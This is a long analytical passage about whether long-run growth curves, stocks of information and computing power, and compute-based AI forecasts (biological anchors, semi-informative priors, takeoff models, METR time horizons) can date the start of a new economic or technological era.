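The researcher Ben Garfinkel objects that the figures for early history are too close to guesses to show what kind of curve growth followed. Scholars often estimate prehistoric populations by multiplying the area people inhabited by the population density of modern hunter-gatherers. A series built this way shows growth whenever people moved into a new continent, whether or not they had invented anything. The estimates also differ, with Kremer's table listing 125,000 people alive a million years ago and Hanson using about half a million for roughly the same period.

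Early output figures are even weaker. Hanson took his from DeLong (1998), who estimated early incomes from population growth, using a relationship that held in roughly 1850–1950. Fitting a curve to both population and output before modern times is therefore only one independent test of the curve.

Kremer answered part of this by arguing that random errors should hide his pattern. If a population estimate is too low, growth in the following period looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly. He also argued that although the proportional errors in prehistoric growth may be huge, nobody doubts that it was extremely slow. He is right, and growth has clearly accelerated over the whole of history. But Hanson's steps accelerate too, so the choice between steps and a smooth curve depends on details in the middle of the record, where the data are poor.

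In Kremer's table, population grew by about 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 200 BC, but by only 0.07 percent a year between AD 1 and 1600, when there were several times as many people. Kremer attributes the slowdown to disasters such as the Black Death and the Mongol conquests. That may well be right, but if disasters can disrupt the link between population size and growth for sixteen centuries, the link is not much use for predicting a particular decade.

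In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko fitted population data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found that a hyperbola does not describe most of the record. Population grew exponentially at first, then somewhat faster, and growth became hyperbolic only around 1700, a change he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If he is right, the hyperbolic pattern, which extrapolates to infinity, lasted about three centuries and belongs to one era. We can learn little from it about what ended earlier eras or what might begin the next.

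His fit has a date problem of its own. He finds that population has been leaving the hyperbola in the twenty-first century, and he replaces the old formula with one that has a rounded top:

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

This turns the infinite population in 2030 into a peak in 2030. The curve is symmetrical, so population would have to fall as fast as it rose and lose almost 30 percent by 2062, when the United Nations expects it to be still rising. In an earlier talk, *The Mathematics of Population Growth*, Yakovenko (2024) put the turning point at 2026. In both cases, the formula is built around the date when the original curve reached infinity, so the peak has to come then.

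The date also depends on the period used. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* extrapolated output from different periods to the date at which it would become infinite. Data from the first five centuries AD gave a date between 1700 and 2000, data from the next five gave about 2100, and data from 1300 to 1950 gave the late twentieth century. These dates are closer to the present than one might expect from such poor data, but they span four centuries, which is too wide a range for dating the start of an era.

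### The slowdown, and whether AI could reverse it

The curve fits the figures since the 1960s worst, though they are the most reliable. Population growth has fallen, and output per head in the richest countries has not accelerated to make up for it. In the United States, output per head has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820.

*Additive Growth* (Philippon 2023) finds that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year, rather than by equal percentages. If productivity rises by 2 units a year, it grows 2 percent when it is at 100 but 1 percent when it reaches 200. The paper also finds that the yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon 2026) reports that professional forecasts follow the additive pattern too. If these findings are right, percentage growth tends to slow within an era, and it accelerates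 only after rare jumps in the yearly amount that earlier data do not predict.

Kremer's mechanism gives a simple reason for the slowdown. More output used to mean more people, and therefore more ideas. That link broke when rich societies stopped having more children as their incomes rose. AI could in principle restore it, because if computers can do research, people can turn more output into more ideas by spending it on computers.

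A simplified version of Roodman's theory shows what this would take. Growth keeps accelerating if:

φ + a/(1 − a) > 0

Here a is the combined share in production of everything people can build up by reinvesting output. The parameter φ measures how existing technology affects the productivity of research spending, and it is negative if ideas get harder to find. In Roodman's example, capital, population and education each have a share of 0.3, so a is 0.9 and a/(1 − a) is 9. Growth then accelerates unless φ is below −9. He calculates from American data that φ is about −3, so ideas could get much harder to find without stopping the acceleration.

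If population no longer responds to income, it drops out and a falls to 0.6. Then a/(1 − a) is 1.5, too small to offset −3, and growth stops accelerating. If machines could do enough of the work that now needs people, a would rise again, and acceleration would resume once a passed 0.75.

This is a serious argument that faster growth is possible, but it assumes that machines and people can replace each other smoothly. If some step in research still needs human judgement, or takes time, as a clinical trial does, that step could hold back everything else however cheap computing becomes. The long curve also can't show when AI will be able to do research, because nothing in the past ten thousand years resembled such AI. To estimate that date, forecasters usually extrapolate computing power and research effort instead.

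The long record makes it unreasonable to treat growth of 2 or 3 percent a year as fixed. The growth rate has risen more than a hundredfold since farming began, so anyone who thinks another rise is impossible needs a reason other than lack of precedent. Economists have no generally accepted explanation of why the rate should now stay constant.

But these curves cannot date the next era. Their dates for infinity include 2004, 2026, 2030 and 2047, and the first two have passed. The equation also fails at infinity, and any acceleration that people would recognise as a new era has to come well before then. With B at 0.55, growth reaches 10 percent a year about 18 years before infinity. If Roodman's median of 2047 is right, the world economy should be growing by about 10 percent a year around 2029. Growth near 3 percent at that point would be strong evidence against the date, but it would not rule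 out AI restarting the acceleration later.

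## Can a stock of information or computing power mark the start of an era?

Some researchers have added up the capacity of the world's storage devices and computers, which measures technology more directly than population or output does. They date the start of an era to when the total passes a level that seems meaningful, such as the capacity of older devices or of the human brain.

A threshold in stored information or computing power can mark the start of an era in three ways. It can be only a naming convention that gives people a convenient date to agree on. It can be a necessary condition, meaning the era could not have begun with less. Or it can be a sufficient condition, meaning the era follows once the capacity exists. A forecaster can date an era from the stock alone only if the threshold is sufficient.

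### Counting the world's bits

The best-known count is by Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*. They covered 60 technologies from 1986 to 2007, including books, vinyl records, hard disks and mobile phones. For each technology, they multiplied the number of devices by the performance per device.

*How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012) uses "optimally compressed bits" as a common unit for comparing devices such as videotapes and hard disks. It counts the binary digits needed to reproduce a device's contents, then reduces that number using the best compression available in 2007. Compression removes data that a machine could predict from the rest. Successive frames of a film are mostly identical, so video shrinks about sixtyfold.

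The adjustment also captures progress in software. In Hilbert and López's example, one megabyte of disk space used for video counts as a sixtieth of a megabyte in 1986, when nobody compressed video, a third in 1993, 0.45 in 2000 and a full megabyte in 2007. The same disk space could therefore hold sixty times as much video in 2007 as in 1986.

By this measure, the world could store 2.6 exabytes (2.6 billion billion bytes) in 1986 and about 295 in 2007. The digital share rose from 25 percent in 2000 to 94 percent in 2007. According to eWeek's *Global Data Storage Capacity Totals 295 Exabytes* (2011), Hilbert said that the digital age "began" in 2002, the first year digital devices could store more than analogue ones.

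Hilbert and López made estimates only for 1986, 1993, 2000 and 2007, so the 2002 crossover is an interpolation. It is fairly safe, because a straight line between the 2000 and 2007 shares reaches 50 percent about two and a half years after 2000, and a logistic curve reaches it after two years.

The choice of unit matters much more. IT World Canada reports that the digital total for 2007 was 276 compressed exabytes, held on 363 exabytes of hardware. That leaves about 19 compressed exabytes on analogue devices. If half of this was video, it would have taken up about 570 exabytes before compression, more than all the world's digital hardware could hold. Without adjusting for compression, analogue storage might still have been ahead in 2007, so the date depends on the adjustment. Hilbert and López were right to make it, since an hour of film should count the same on a tape as on a disc.

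The date also depends on which capacity is measured. Most two-way telecommunication has been digital since 1990, while only a quarter of broadcasting was digital in 2007. The same crossover rule would therefore start the digital age in 1990 if applied to telecommunication, in 2002 if applied to storage, and some time after 2007 if applied to broadcasting.

### What the crossover shows about the economy

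Most of the bits were video and sound, so the crossover date mainly reflects when films and music moved from tapes to discs and hard drives. It shows very little about the economy. By Hilbert and López's estimates, a minute of television contains as much information as roughly 12 million written words. Paper held 0.33 percent of all stored information in 1986 and 0.007 percent in 2007, so the date would barely have changed even if every office in the world had moved its files onto computers.

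The inventory also measures capacity rather than use. Hilbert and López had no reliable figures on how full the world's disks were, so the inventory counts an empty disk as much as a full one, and it counts every copy of a film. They state that the number of bits does not measure their value. Between 1986 and 2007, general-purpose computing capacity grew by 58 percent a year, or about 15,000-fold overall, while world output grew by 6 percent a year and a little more than tripled, so the value of an extra unit of computing must have fallen enormously.

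Productivity does not change in any consistent way when a new technology overtakes an old one. Steam overtook water as a source of British power in about 1830, when its contribution to growth was starting to become significant. Digital storage overtook analogue storage in 2002, seven years into the American productivity revival and two years before it ended. *The Digital Age Begins*, on the online timeline History of Information, lists 2002 as the start of the digital age. The date is harmless as a naming convention, but there is no evidence that anything in the economy depended on digital storage reaching half of the total.

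### Moravec's estimate of the brain

The human brain seems to offer a less arbitrary threshold, because people already know what a brain can do, but it is hard to convert brains into computing power. Hilbert and López compared the world's general-purpose computers in 2007, which could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions a second, with the maximum number of nerve impulses that human brains could fire. By that measure the computers matched 64 people, but by an earlier estimate from the roboticist Hans Moravec, they would have matched 64,000.

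In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understood its function and had written computer programs that did similar work. His calculation had three steps:

- The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
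- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 trillion (10^14) instructions a second.

The last step assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computation per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec supported his estimate by comparing it with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's chess hardware did the equivalent of about 3 trillion instructions a second, a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain, and he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he had no separate evidence for that efficiency, so a very different estimate could have fitted the comparison equally well with a different assumed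 efficiency.

Moravec dated human-level machines from when a computer capable of 100 trillion instructions per second would cost about $1,000, not from when the first supercomputer reached that speed. He thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to do what any person could do. Extrapolating from past prices, he expected the $1,000 machine in the 2020s.

He had changed both the number and the price before, as he recounted in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec 2004).

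| When he made the estimate | Operations per second | Type of machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, costing a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer | 2020s |

The last tenfold increase came from scaling up the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. A hundredfold uncertainty matters less when computing improves quickly. If the power that $1,000 buys doubles every year, as Moravec thought it was doing in the late 1990s, a hundredfold error moves the date by less than seven years. If it doubles every three and a half years, the same error moves the date by 23 years. Later forecasters also used comparisons with the brain, which they called biological anchors.

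### Kurzweil's two thresholds

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), used two thresholds. The first was a machine with the computing power of one human brain, which he estimated at 10^16 calculations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. He expected that much computing to cost about $1,000 by 2020.

His second threshold dated what he called the Singularity, a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability". He placed it in 2045, when the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the arithmetic. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations a second, his estimate for all living human brains combined. If the world spent $1 trillion a year on computing, it could buy a billion times that capacity each year.

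By the same reckoning, the computers produced in one year would, in the early 2030s, match the computing power of all human brains. Kurzweil thought this too small a change to count as the Singularity. AI Impacts objects that he gave no clear reason why equality would be too little and a billion times as much would be enough. This is the most serious weakness in his date for the Singularity. AI Impacts also points out that he calculated a flow, the computers made in a year, when his argument needs the stock of computers in use, but this matters less because computers do not last long.

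### What happened to hardware prices

The largest machines have reached both estimates of one brain's computing power. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10^14 operations a second in 2005, and Japan's K computer passed 10^16 in 2011, close to when Kurzweil had expected a machine to do so. No machine with human abilities followed in either case.

The $1,000 thresholds are harder to check because the answer depends on which operations one counts. Graphics cards, which do many simple calculations at once, offer the most arithmetic for the money. Nvidia's GTX 580 cost $499 in late 2010 and could do about 1.6 trillion ordinary (32-bit) operations a second. Its RTX 5080 cost $999 in January 2025 and could do about 56 trillion. The computing power $1,000 buys therefore grew about eighteenfold in fourteen years, doubling about every three and a half years.

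At that rate, $1,000 would buy Moravec's 10^14 in about 2027 and Kurzweil's 10^16 in about 2050, thirty years later than he forecast. These dates are rough because they rest on the launch prices of two cards and ignore inflation and the cost of the rest of the computer. With the less precise 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, cards costing less than $1,000 reached 10^14 in about 2020, but the RTX 5080 falls well short of 10^16 even with its least precise arithmetic. Moravec's hardware forecast was good, while Kurzweil's was too optimistic by a factor of more than a hundred at ordinary precision.

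Kurzweil went wrong mainly because he expected progress to keep speeding up. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil 2001), he plotted 49 calculating machines and found that computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years before 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Then the doubling time lengthened. Computing speed per dollar would now have to double every six months from 2025 to reach the level he predicted for 2045.

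The 2020s also brought AI systems that can converse and write programs, which makes Moravec's date look even better. But companies trained these systems on thousands of expensive chips rather than $1,000 computers, and spent far more than the twenty million dollars that Moravec thought nobody would spend. He had assumed that the money would buy only one artificial person, although he noted in the same paper that developers could train a program once on a very large computer and then copy it to any number of small ones. Copying makes expensive training worthwhile, so the price of a brain-sized machine limits how cheaply people can run AI more than whether anyone can build it.

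### Three eras of training compute

Another way to use computing power is to look for breaks in its growth, with no comparison to the brain. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues did this in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). They collected 123 milestone systems and estimated each one's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. They then "tentatively" divided the history of machine learning into three eras:

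| Era | Began | Training compute doubled about every |
|---|---|---|
| Pre Deep Learning | 1950s | 20 months |
| Deep Learning | 2010–12 | 6 months |
| Large-Scale | Late 2015 | 10 months |

They placed the first break where the trend steepened, around when researchers began training neural networks with many layers on graphics cards. They placed the second at the arrival of AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, and other company projects that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as typical systems. To decide which systems belonged to this group, they measured how far each one's compute exceeded that of others from around the same time and chose a cut-off.

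The first break has held up well, but the second has not. Later charts from Epoch AI, the research institute that Sevilla directs, show a single trend from 2010 onwards, with training compute growing four- to fivefold a year and no separate large-scale era. The original figures suggested that the division would not last. Training compute doubled every 6 months for ordinary systems, which is fourfold growth a year, and every 10 months for large ones, which is about 2.3-fold. At those rates, ordinary systems would close a gap of 10 to 100 times in roughly four to eight years.

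The large projects of 2015 showed that companies had become willing to spend much more on a single system. But a few very large projects can look like a new trend until everyone else catches up, so a break in a short series is weak evidence for a new era. Training compute also measures what developers put into their systems, so even the well-supported break around 2010 dates a change in research and doesn't show when the wider economy changed.

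### Was the computing power necessary, or enough?

The best evidence that AI needed more computing power comes from 1960 to 1990, when researchers did not have it. Moravec points out that computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful in that period, but the machines available to AI programs stayed at about one million instructions a second. As prices fell, laboratories with limited money bought cheaper computers. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled every year, and programs that could read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles soon followed. The world's total stock of computing power would have been a poor guide to AI's progress between 1960 and 1990, because AI researchers used so little of it.

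Many researchers at the time disagreed with Moravec. John McCarthy, a founder of the field and Moravec's adviser, wrote that existing computers were already powerful enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. The history of AI since then favours Moravec, because the most capable systems have all needed far more computing power than McCarthy had. But this does not show that any particular level was necessary. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, was trained on two GTX 580 graphics cards, which together had about a thirtieth of the power Moravec thought a brain required. Better methods also reduce the amount needed. Hilbert and López note that making an algorithm twice as fast is worth about a year and a half of hardware progress, and that nobody has the statistics to include such gains in a worldwide total.

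Neither forecaster thought that hardware was enough. Moravec expected computers as powerful as the brain to be cheap before 2030, but *Rise of the Robots* gave 2050 as the date by which such machines would start to rival human intelligence. Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected scientists to work out how the brain operates by the mid-2020s and get the software from that. Developers of language models instead trained them on huge amounts of text without first understanding the brain.

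If software arrives later than the hardware it needs, spare capacity builds up in the meantime. The Foresight Institute raised this possibility in a discussion of Moravec's figures, asking what would happen if someone found the missing method when enough computing to run it was already cheap and plentiful. People could then use the method almost at once on machines they already owned. The stock of computing power would largely determine how quickly the effects spread, though it could not have been used to predict the date of the discovery.

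## How do AI forecasters turn accumulated compute and effort into a date?

Moravec and Kurzweil expected human-level machines once as much computing power as a human brain became cheap. Later forecasters have mostly estimated how much compute or research it would take to build such a machine, and how quickly people are accumulating it. Many forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Others forecast transformative AI or something narrower, and these different milestones explain some of the disagreement between their dates.

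### Treating past effort as failed attempts

The simplest method ignores how AI works. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, when the field of AI began, and has since learned only how much effort researchers have put in and that they have not built AGI. He asks when this person should expect AGI to arrive.

He treats each year as a trial that could have produced AGI. Under Laplace's rule, after n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). With 64 years of failure by the end of 2020, this gives a chance of about 20 percent that AGI arrives by the end of 2036. But the same rule implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50 percent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten, which is far too optimistic for any ambitious research project.

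Davidson therefore chooses the chance of success on the first trial, f, instead of accepting Laplace's 50 percent. After n failures, the chance on the next trial is:

1 / (n + 1/f)

His central value for f is 1/300, so after 64 failures the chance is 1/364. Multiplying the chances of failure over the next m years and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

m / (1/f + n + m − 1)

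For the 16 years to the end of 2036, this is 16/379, or about 4 percent.

Sixty-four years of failure lower the yearly chance of success only from 1/300 to 1/364, so the forecast depends mostly on f, the chance assigned to the first year. An f of 1/1000 gives a probability of 1.5 percent, and an f of 1/100 gives 9 percent. Davidson chose this range by looking at comparable efforts, including 11 major scientific and technological advances that took a median of 75 years. He calls his arguments for the range fairly weak.

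Counting calendar years also gives a year with a handful of researchers the same weight as a year with thousands. In another version, a trial is a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. Davidson estimated that AI research had been growing by about 11 percent a year, while American research as a whole had grown by 4.3 percent. At those rates, one year of AI research contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a typical year of research. The 64 past years count as 159 trials and the 16 future years as 40, so the formula gives 40/498, or 8 percent.

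He also tried defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the most compute anyone had used to develop one system. The price of compute had fallen about a hundred-billionfold since 1956, and he expected it to fall another hundredfold by 2036 while spending also rose. Under this definition, many trials occur in a short time, which raises the estimate to about 10 percent. He reached 15 percent by giving half the weight to the idea that serious attempts began only when developers had roughly enough compute to run and test a brain-sized system.

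| What counts as a trial | Low f | Central f | High f |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more compute in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson put the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 at 8 percent, after averaging over the different versions and allowing a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible.

The method leaves out how close AI seems to be to the goal. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, the calendar-year version will have 70 failures and ten years left, and its estimate will drop from 4.2 to 2.6 percent. The drop would be the same whether AI had improved enormously since 2020 or not at all. Davidson acknowledges that the method excludes what many people consider the most important evidence, and he offers his figures as a starting point for people to adjust.

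### Biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) forecast when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive by estimating how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, and when a developer could afford that much.

Nobody had trained such a model, so she used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and considered several ways of counting the computation behind it. The medians below are hers, and the weights are as listed by Epoch AI. The remaining 10 percent of the weight covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

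| Anchor | Basis | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain growing up, to about age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10^31 | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback over months or years | 10^38 | 20% |
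| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to calculate. If a brain does 10^15 operations a second, it does 10^24 in the billion seconds it takes to reach its peak. That was only about ten times the compute used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra doubted that engineers could match the efficiency of human learning so soon, and thought that if so little compute were enough, somebody would probably have noticed. So she raised the anchor's median to 10^28 operations.

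She gave most weight to the three anchors that assume a brain-sized neural network. For these, the calculation is:

training compute = F × H × D

F is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. Cotra's central value was 10^16, ten times her estimate for the brain. D is the number of data points needed in training, which increases with the size of the model. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds it takes to find out whether a change has made the model better or worse. With a typical short horizon of 32 subjective seconds, a median of 10^31 training operations implies about 3 × 10^13 data points.

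Cotra was most uncertain about H, the horizon. A model learning to write grammatical English gets feedback on almost every word, so its horizon is very short. But people can learn complicated new skills over months or years, and evolution may have needed whole lifetimes of feedback to produce that ability. If developers have to train a model in the same way, the requirement rises ten-millionfold, from 10^31 to 10^38.

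### From a requirement to a year

According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra forecast three trends to get from compute to a date. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. The price of compute would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 percent of the output of the world's largest economy. Combining these forecasts with the anchors gave an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

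In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median date for transformative AI earlier, to about 2040, with a 15 percent chance by 2030 and a 60 percent chance by 2050. She did so because AI had progressed faster than she expected, she thought short-horizon training was more likely to be enough, and she had adopted a less demanding definition of "transformative". Because the definition changed, the new date isn't fully comparable with the old one.

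Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that John Crox compared the assumptions about trends in Cotra's model, and in a later one by Davidson, with Epoch AI's data for 2020–25. Both models had forecast spending and chip prices fairly well. Their large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which grew about threefold each year rather than the 1.3-fold they had assumed.

Forecasters multiply physical compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute". By Crox's figures, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold growth used in the models. Over six years, the difference compounds to a factor of about 700.

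Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match the 2012 program AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark. That assumption was reasonable but turned out to be wrong. She had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her forecasting model.

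When Crox put the corrected figures into Davidson's later model, its forecast for AGI moved to 2030. The correction replaces guesses about the speed of accumulation with measurements, but nobody has measured how much compute AGI requires, so the 2030 date still depends on comparisons with brains and evolution.

### What it means to pass the lowest anchors

GPT-3, one of the largest models of 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. According to Epoch AI, Google's PaLM took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022, more than the unadjusted count for a human lifetime. In Crox's figures, physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at that rate puts the largest training runs of 2026 at roughly 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

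Cotra's anchors assume the algorithms of 2020, so they should be compared with effective compute. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3, it would be about 4.5 × 10^29 in 2026. That is well past the adjusted lifetime anchor of 10^28 and about a twentieth of the short-horizon median. At the same pace, it would reach the short-horizon median in late 2027, the medium-horizon median in 2031 and the evolution median in 2037. The dates for the higher anchors are probably too early, because spending cannot keep growing so fast and Cotra thought algorithmic progress would eventually run out.

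The world has passed the lifetime anchor without an industrial revolution, so that much effective compute was not enough with the methods developers used. This should increase the weight on the higher anchors, but only slightly, because Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5 percent. Passing it also weakens one reason for expecting AGI to be far off, which was that nobody could yet afford as much computation as a person uses to grow up.

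Astral Codex Ten argues that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out because existing AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds. But this confuses how long a task takes people with Cotra's horizon, which is how long feedback takes in training. A model that learned from quick feedback may still be able to do long tasks. Effective compute also hasn't reached the short-horizon anchor's median yet.

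The anchors may be more useful as limits. Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* accepts most of the specific criticisms of Cotra's report but still finds it valuable for setting limits. If evolution produced human intelligence through what was effectively an enormous blind search, developers with as much compute as evolution used would have a good chance of succeeding even with crude methods. This gives a rough latest date. The low anchors are much weaker evidence for an earliest date, because better algorithms could always reduce the compute needed.

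### The beginning and end of a takeoff

A single date for AGI also doesn't show how long the transition takes. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, defines takeoff as the period from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised it.

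He estimated that reaching the end takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute as reaching the start, though he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times was plausible. He then worked out how quickly developers would cross this gap:

1. If only human investment drives progress, effective compute grows about 3-fold a year, and a 10,000-fold increase takes about eight years.
2. A more careful model of the obstacles to human research lengthens this to about 12 years.
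3. Letting AI take over part of the research and raise economic output shortens it to about five.
4. Running the model many times with different inputs gives a median of about three, with a tenth of the runs taking under 0.8 years and a tenth taking over 12.5.

The same model gave a median date of 2043 for AGI, ten years earlier than Cotra's method, although it used her estimates of the compute required. At the 10.7-fold yearly growth that Crox reports, developers would cross the 10,000-fold gap in less than four years, even without further acceleration from AI.

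Like the one-percent rule for electricity, this rule dates a transition by a somewhat arbitrary threshold. Davidson thought 5 percent would be too low, because one success such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach it, and 50 percent too high, because by then the effects could already be transformative. But his rule measures what AI could do if organisations made an effort, whereas the electricity rule measured motors that factories had already installed. His model leaves out delays like the decades factories took to get the full benefit of electric motors, so its takeoff could be over before much of it appeared in the productivity statistics. His own forecast kept the median at three years but allowed a 10 percent chance of more than 20.

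It would also be hard to tell when a takeoff had begun, because nobody has a complete list of cognitive tasks, and the tasks change as new work appears. In 2023 Davidson put the share of these tasks that AI could readily automate at under 1 percent, based on estimates of the AI market's size.

### Does compute measure capability?

All the compute-based models assume that AI improves fairly smoothly as effective compute increases. In response to Cotra's report, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a new approach could make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with aeroplanes, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could by 1920. More of the old inputs would not have helped much without the missing ideas.

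The smooth trend has mostly held so far, but capabilities began improving faster around 2024, when developers started letting models do much more computation while answering a question. Training compute doesn't measure that extra computation or the quality of the training data, and Davidson's model doesn't include data quality as a separate input.

Effective compute is meant to capture at least the improvements in algorithms, but this makes it partly circular. Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much compute different models need to reach the same capability. If better data or cleverer training makes a model more capable, the gain counts as additional effective compute. Effective compute therefore tracks capability quite closely by construction. It is less useful for predicting capability, because no one can count it in advance the way they can count chips.

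The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that uses a model of this kind, wrote in 2026 that treating training compute as the one number that determines capability seems "increasingly fraught". It now displays its forecasts on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Others have tried to measure directly how much work AI systems can do.

### Time horizons

The best-known attempt comes from METR, an organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR gives a system tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do the same ones. It then fits a curve for each system, which in its simplest form is:

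ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t)

Here p is the chance that the system completes a task that takes people time t, and β measures how sharply its success falls on longer tasks. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50 percent, so h is the system's time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI can run.

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's figures for several leading models:

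| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Between the first and last of these models, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling about every 4.7 months. Since o1 it has doubled about every 3.4 months, but this apparent acceleration is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could show its limit, and METR's range for its horizon was 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time since o1 would be 4.8 months at the low end of that range and 2.1 months at the high end.

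METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and in November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities have kept improving exponentially but that models are weaker on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single horizon therefore can't describe everything a system can do, and it probably overstates AI's ability on the kinds of work that are hardest to check.

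Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not be equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes and rises more steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid progress between GPT-4 and o1 came from crossing this easier range, so a forecaster who treats that progress as typical could misjudge how much improvement the later doublings represent.

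*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a broader objection. It argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than METR's trend implies. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasters predicted. This evidence matters because it comes from the work that forecasters ultimately care about. But people tend to give better systems harder and vaguer assignments, which could hide some of the improvement. Naam also had little comparable data from Anthropic, and a few months is a short time to judge a trend.

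METR has also tried a measure that takes cost into account. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI system and a person would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) reports horizons from $0 to $3,300 for six models that tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Above those budgets, people were better value. The test was hard because the models started from a program that volunteers had already improved many times, and one project is too little to support a general forecast.

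### From a horizon to a date

To get a date from a time horizon, forecasters have to choose what length of task matters and predict how the trend will continue. Suppose the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every four months.

| Horizon thought necessary | Doublings needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | Mid-2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | Mid-2028 |
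| Ten working years | 10.7 | Late 2029 |

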